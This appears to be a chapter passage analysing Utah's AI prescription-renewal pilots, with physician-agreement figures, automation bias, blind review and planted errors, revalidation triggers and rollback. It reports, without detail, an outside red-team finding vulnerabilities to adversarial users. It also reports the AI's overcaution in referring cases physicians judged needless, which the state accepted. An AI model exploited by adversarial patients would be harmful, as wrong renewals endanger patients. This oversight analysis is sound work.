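Another new pilot, by August AI, will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. HealthDay reports that August needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Doctronic's and Legion's agreements would be stronger with the same requirement, because a company can complete a set number of cases while a worrying result is still unexplained.

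### Who reviews and who reports

Doctronic's own physicians review its AI's decisions, and the company sends the state a monthly report with the number of renewals and refusals, the agreement rates and any complaints. It must also report harm to patients, but only harm it learns of. A patient who bleeds internally after a bad renewal will probably go to an emergency department, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

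Legion also reports to the state monthly. Nolla's arrangement gives an outsider a bigger role, because a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews. The state does not endorse any of the three systems.

Utah also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescribers on renewals they leave to Doctronic's AI. Patients can still sue Doctronic if its AI harms them. But physicians who sign off renewals without reading them would normally risk losing their licences, and that risk is smaller in the later stages.

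### Doctronic's results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, converted below to counts per 1,000 requests.

| The AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
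| Pass to a physician (28%) | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 thought the AI was too cautious |

Physicians therefore agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions. The 65 doubtful renewals matter more than the 87 needless referrals, which took up physicians' time but put nobody in danger. The state's AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

Doctronic prefers a figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare reports is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians accepted the renewal. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also rechecked the approvals, the share accepted by both could not have exceeded 91% and would probably have been lower.

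Doctronic would fail Legion's first gate, which allows four disagreements in 250, at either agreement rate. It would have about 22 disagreements at 91% and seven or eight at 97%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a physician who asks for a blood test may approve the renewal once the result arrives. It still shows why it matters to write down a pass mark and a definition of disagreement before the results come in.

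Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Matching that rate is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. However, if physicians often disagree about renewals, one physician's approval is weaker evidence that a renewal was right.

#### Incidents and the red-team report

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians on a published scale and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

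An outside group had also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reported potential vulnerabilities when users are adversarial. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled drugs. Red teaming can show what a dishonest patient might obtain, but it reveals little about how often an honest patient gets the wrong renewal, which is the failure rate the gates are meant to check.

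#### Later figures

Journalists later obtained data that Doctronic had sent to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which summarises their report, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, that is more than 2% of them.

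Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events. Even if the company would have heard about every adverse event, a true rate of 1 in 200 would still be possible after 600 renewals without one. In the first stage, physicians also approved renewals before they went out, so the record reflects the combined work of the AI and its reviewers.

The first stage lasted longer than Doctronic hoped. In July the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, the Associated Press reported, but seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first stage. It is unclear from the later figures whether that stage has ended. If the stage requires 250 prescriptions per class of drug, fewer than 600 renewals could have completed it for at most two classes.

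#### What kind of evidence this is

These results are reported evidence because Doctronic's physicians judged the cases and Doctronic submitted the totals. Appearing on a government website does not make the results more reliable. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state, and in October officials announced a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

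If the volunteers choose the cases themselves and judge them from the original records, Utah will have its first regulator-verified evidence on the AI, rather than an outside opinion on evidence Doctronic selected. Even then, they would miss whatever Doctronic's records leave out, so they should also contact a sample of patients and compare the AI's notes with the patients' own medical records.

### The call for suspension

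On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

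The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

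The officials also objected that 11 of the 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board met in public a month later and ratified the letter unanimously, although two of the members present had not signed it, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

The state's main argument is reasonable within limits, because the AI has little authority while a physician must approve its decisions, and most of the danger comes later. But the reviewers judged renewals on the information that the AI had gathered. The AI questions patients and checks a pharmacy database, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that it can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A reviewer with the same file can't notice the missing result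 either. The promise to cancel if Doctronic misses its benchmarks is also weak because the benchmarks have no numbers.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed tightening the pilot while it was running. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and would ask about signs of bleeding before renewing any of three blood thinners. It would also encourage patients to share their health records and delete a clause in its terms that denied liability for malpractice. HealthDay reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs.

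The office decided against making access to health records compulsory, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. That reason is serious, but the office's other reason, that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory tests, is hard to accept. In the same memorandum, the office asks for current test results before blood thinners are renewed, and the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that also requires blood tests.

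### Why a reviewer's approval can lose its value

All three pilots test the AI by whether a physician agrees with it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the board, warned that supervision can turn into rubber-stamping when a clinic values speed. Experiments on other tasks suggest that even conscientious reviewers can slip into rubber-stamping.

People who see a computer's answer first tend to move towards it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions in the main test, 12 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

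Attention also fades when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find a tool among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a prescription is a different task, but errors there also become rarer as the AI improves, which gives its reviewers less practice at finding them.

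An AI looks better when its reviewers are inattentive. Suppose an AI gets 30 of 1,000 renewals wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors records 27 disagreements, and the AI fails Legion's second gate by a wide margin. A tired reviewer who catches 30% records nine, and the same AI passes.

Reviewers may also have reasons not to disagree. A physician whose employer hopes to automate renewals knows which result the employer wants, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Nobody has shown that Doctronic's physicians were lenient, and they did question 9% of the recommended renewals. But we can't tell from the company's own data how many more an outsider would have questioned.

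### Blind reviews and planted errors

The simplest remedy for automation bias is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. So this order makes people more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. An organisation measuring an AI needs that independence, and a third physician can settle the disagreements.

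Blind review takes longer, so an organisation might use it for one case in ten and let physicians see the AI's answer in the rest. If agreement is 99% in the ordinary reviews and 93% in the blind ones, the ordinary reviews overstate the AI's reliability. The blind sample has to include cases that the first reviewer approved. Doctronic's second reviews left those cases out, which is why its 97% figure is hard to interpret.

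Planting errors measures a reviewer's attention. Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. A clinic could slip in invented requests that a physician should refuse, such as one from a patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, and block them from reaching a pharmacy.

Planted errors can also be used to correct for the real errors a reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%, and finds 21 real ones in 1,000 renewals, the best estimate of the total number of real errors is 21 ÷ 0.70, or 30. With only 40 planted errors, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so the true failure rate is probably between 2.6% and 3.8%. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

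Planting errors can keep reviewers alert too. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. The benefit lasted into long stretches with few targets. Several other methods they tried did not prevent these misses.

None of this removes the conflict of interest. As with auditors, an outsider would have to assign and pay the reviewers. Public Citizen has asked that boards require a record of every time a clinician overrides an AI, which would be cheaper and would at least reveal any reviewer who never overrides it.

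### When old evidence stops counting

Evidence collected in stages applies to one version of a system, working on certain cases in certain conditions. A revalidation trigger is an event after which that evidence no longer counts until someone renews it. The organisation should list its triggers before launch, because a team that has just updated the system will find reasons to call the change minor.

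| Trigger | What the old evidence no longer covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a lower bar for acting without a person | How the system decides | Retest, then return to approval before each decision |
| New drug or group of patients | The new cases | Start those cases at the first stage and leave the rest alone |
| Change in an outside source, such as pharmacy records | The information behind each decision | Rerun recent cases and have people approve those affected |
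| Serious incident | The belief that such failures are rare enough | Stop similar cases at once and investigate |
| Errors or referrals outside the agreed range | Present conditions | Go down a stage until someone has explained the change |
| Expiry date | Anything not renewed by then | Go down a stage |

Doctronic's pilot may soon meet the first trigger. Its proposal provides for regular updates, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers had found 31% of its referrals too cautious. But physicians thought the other 69% were right. The additional renewals would come from the kinds of requests that the AI now refers as doubtful, so the 91% agreement rate on its earlier renewals is weak evidence about them. The part of Doctronic's agreement that sets out the three stages does not require the count of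 250 patients to restart after such a change.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, calls this danger "scope creep". TechTarget reports her warning that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than the system first received.

#### Expiry dates

Evidence should have an expiry date even if nobody has noticed a change. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that something important about the insurer's claims agent or its customers changes unnoticed. After m months, the chance that the old evidence still applies is 0.98ᵐ. In the earlier example with a failure limit of 1.5%, the insurer could accept at most a 10.5% chance that its evidence was false. Ageing alone pushes the chance past that level between the fifth and sixth months, so the evidence should expire after five. With the stricter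 limit of 0.6%, it would expire in less than a month, and the insurer would have to monitor the agent almost continuously.

The 2% is a guess, but an organisation can replace it with a figure from its own record of surprises. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. That limits how long Utah's permission can continue without a new decision, but it doesn't require anybody to repeat the tests.

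#### Samples that are too small

The trigger for too many errors works only if people review enough cases to notice them. Doctronic's third stage calls for a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, that would be between three and seven cases a month. If the AI suddenly started getting one renewal in ten wrong, a sample of seven would contain no errors 48% of the time. Requiring reviewers to check a fixed number of cases, such as 100 a month or all of them if there are fewer, would avoid this. Volume would probably grow if Utah removed the physicians from each decision, but the first months would be the most dangerous.

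### Changes agreed in advance

Repeating every test after every small change would discourage companies from fixing faults. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised for medical devices in December 2022. The company submits the plan with its original application, and if the FDA accepts it, the company can make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

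Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan for changing an AI device has three parts. The first describes each intended change, such as retraining the software on images from a new camera. The second describes how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and what results that version must achieve. The third assesses the risks and benefits, including how several changes might interact. If an update fails its tests, the company should not release it under the plan. The company must generally submit a change outside the plan to the FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

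Updates must pass this check, and it makes it harder for a company to adjust the pass mark after seeing the result. The company still runs the tests, so the evidence for each update is reported evidence, collected by a method the regulator has approved. An organisation that needs stronger evidence can have an outsider keep the test cases.

Utah could write such a plan into its agreements. It can't assume that the FDA has one for Doctronic, whose executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. The executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

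### Rollback, suspension and decisions already made

An organisation can withdraw authority without switching a system off. It can return the system to an earlier stage, restore an earlier version, or remove only the affected cases, as Utah did with flecainide. Returning to a stage where people approve the system's decisions keeps the service running and continues to produce evidence, but a clinic that dismissed its reviewers when the AI reached the final stage has no one to do the approving. The organisation can restore an earlier version only if the underlying model is still available, and the supplier may have retired it.

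Under Doctronic's agreement, the state's AI office or the company can end the pilot at any time, for any reason. The licensing board can only advise. Pharmacists and patients can have a physician review a particular renewal, but can't stop the others. It would be reasonable to let the board, or one named physician outside the company, return the AI to the first stage for two weeks while the office investigates, since little would be lost if the alarm proved false.

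Suspending an AI system's authority should require less evidence than restoring it. The person who sees the first signs of a fault seldom has proof, and waiting for it may harm more patients. To regain its authority, the system should have to pass the tests it originally passed to get it. Companies could fear frivolous suspensions, so whoever orders one should have to publish the reason.

Withdrawing a system's authority does not help people already affected by its errors. A patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed may still have up to 90 days of pills. The organisation therefore has to find every decision the fault may have affected, have a person review them, starting with the most dangerous, and correct the wrong ones. An insurer can reopen a refused claim, but a clinic may have to phone patients the same day.

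Widening or withdrawing an AI system's authority depends on records that show which version made each decision and what information it had. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, which a later review would need, but the agreement exempts it from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available. A patient's new doctor might then struggle to find out why the AI renewed a drug.

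### One update, step by step

The earlier renewal agent example shows how these rules work together (all figures are invented). Version 3.2 issues 3,000 renewals a month, and physicians review a sample. At most 5 in 1,000 renewals are allowed to be mistakes, and at most 1 in 1,000 is allowed to be dangerous. The vendor wants to release version 3.3, which uses a new language model and passes 15% of requests to a physician instead of 20%.

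The clinic's change plan lets the vendor correct wording and update the list of drug interactions after a short test. Version 3.3 has a new model and a lower referral rate, either of which requires revalidation, so the clinic keeps using version 3.2 while it tests 3.3.

To compare version 3.3 with version 3.2, an outside firm runs it on 4,000 past requests that physicians have already judged without seeing any AI's answer. Version 3.2 renewed 3,200 of them and made 8 mistakes. The two versions make the same decision on 94% of requests, but 3.3 renews 220 that 3.2 referred, and 13 of those renewals are mistakes. It also refers 20 that 3.2 renewed, which avoids 2 of the old mistakes. Version 3.3 therefore makes 19 mistakes in 3,400 renewals, or 0.56%, and fails.

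Eleven of the 13 new mistakes involve blood thinners, so the vendor produces version 3.4, which sends all requests for blood thinners to a physician. The firm can't reuse the original 4,000 requests because the vendor has adapted the agent to them. Version 3.4 issues 3,300 renewals on 4,000 new requests, with 8 mistakes, none of them dangerous. The upper bounds are 0.44% for all mistakes and 0.09% for dangerous ones, both within the limits. This test costs much more than the first because physicians have to judge all 3,300 renewals.

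Old requests contain patients' answers to version 3.2's questions, so they can't show whether version 3.4 interviews people well. Physicians therefore go back to approving renewals for 3.4's first 250 live cases. They decide each one before seeing the agent's answer, and the clinic plants some errors among them. Finding no mistakes by the agent would only rule out a mistake rate above 1.2%, but 250 cases are enough to expose a badly broken interview.

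Version 3.4 passes and returns to sampling, and the clinic reviews 300 renewals each month. If it finds four or more mistakes in a month, it sends the version back to approval. At a true error rate of 0.25%, this rule causes a false alarm in fewer than 1 month in 100. If the rate jumps to 3%, the rule has a 98% chance of catching it in the first month. It would catch a rise to 1% in a given month only about a third of the time, so the clinic also adds up the results over several months.

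In the second month the sample contains five mistakes. Four concern patients of one pharmacy chain, which has changed how it records doses. The clinic withdraws the agent's authority over requests from that chain's customers and has physicians approve each one. Restoring version 3.2 would not help, because it reads the same records. The agent keeps its authority over the other requests once a further sample of them shows no excess of errors. The logs list 410 renewals already issued from the altered records. Physicians check these within two days, starting with heart drugs, and call the patients whose dose was wrong.
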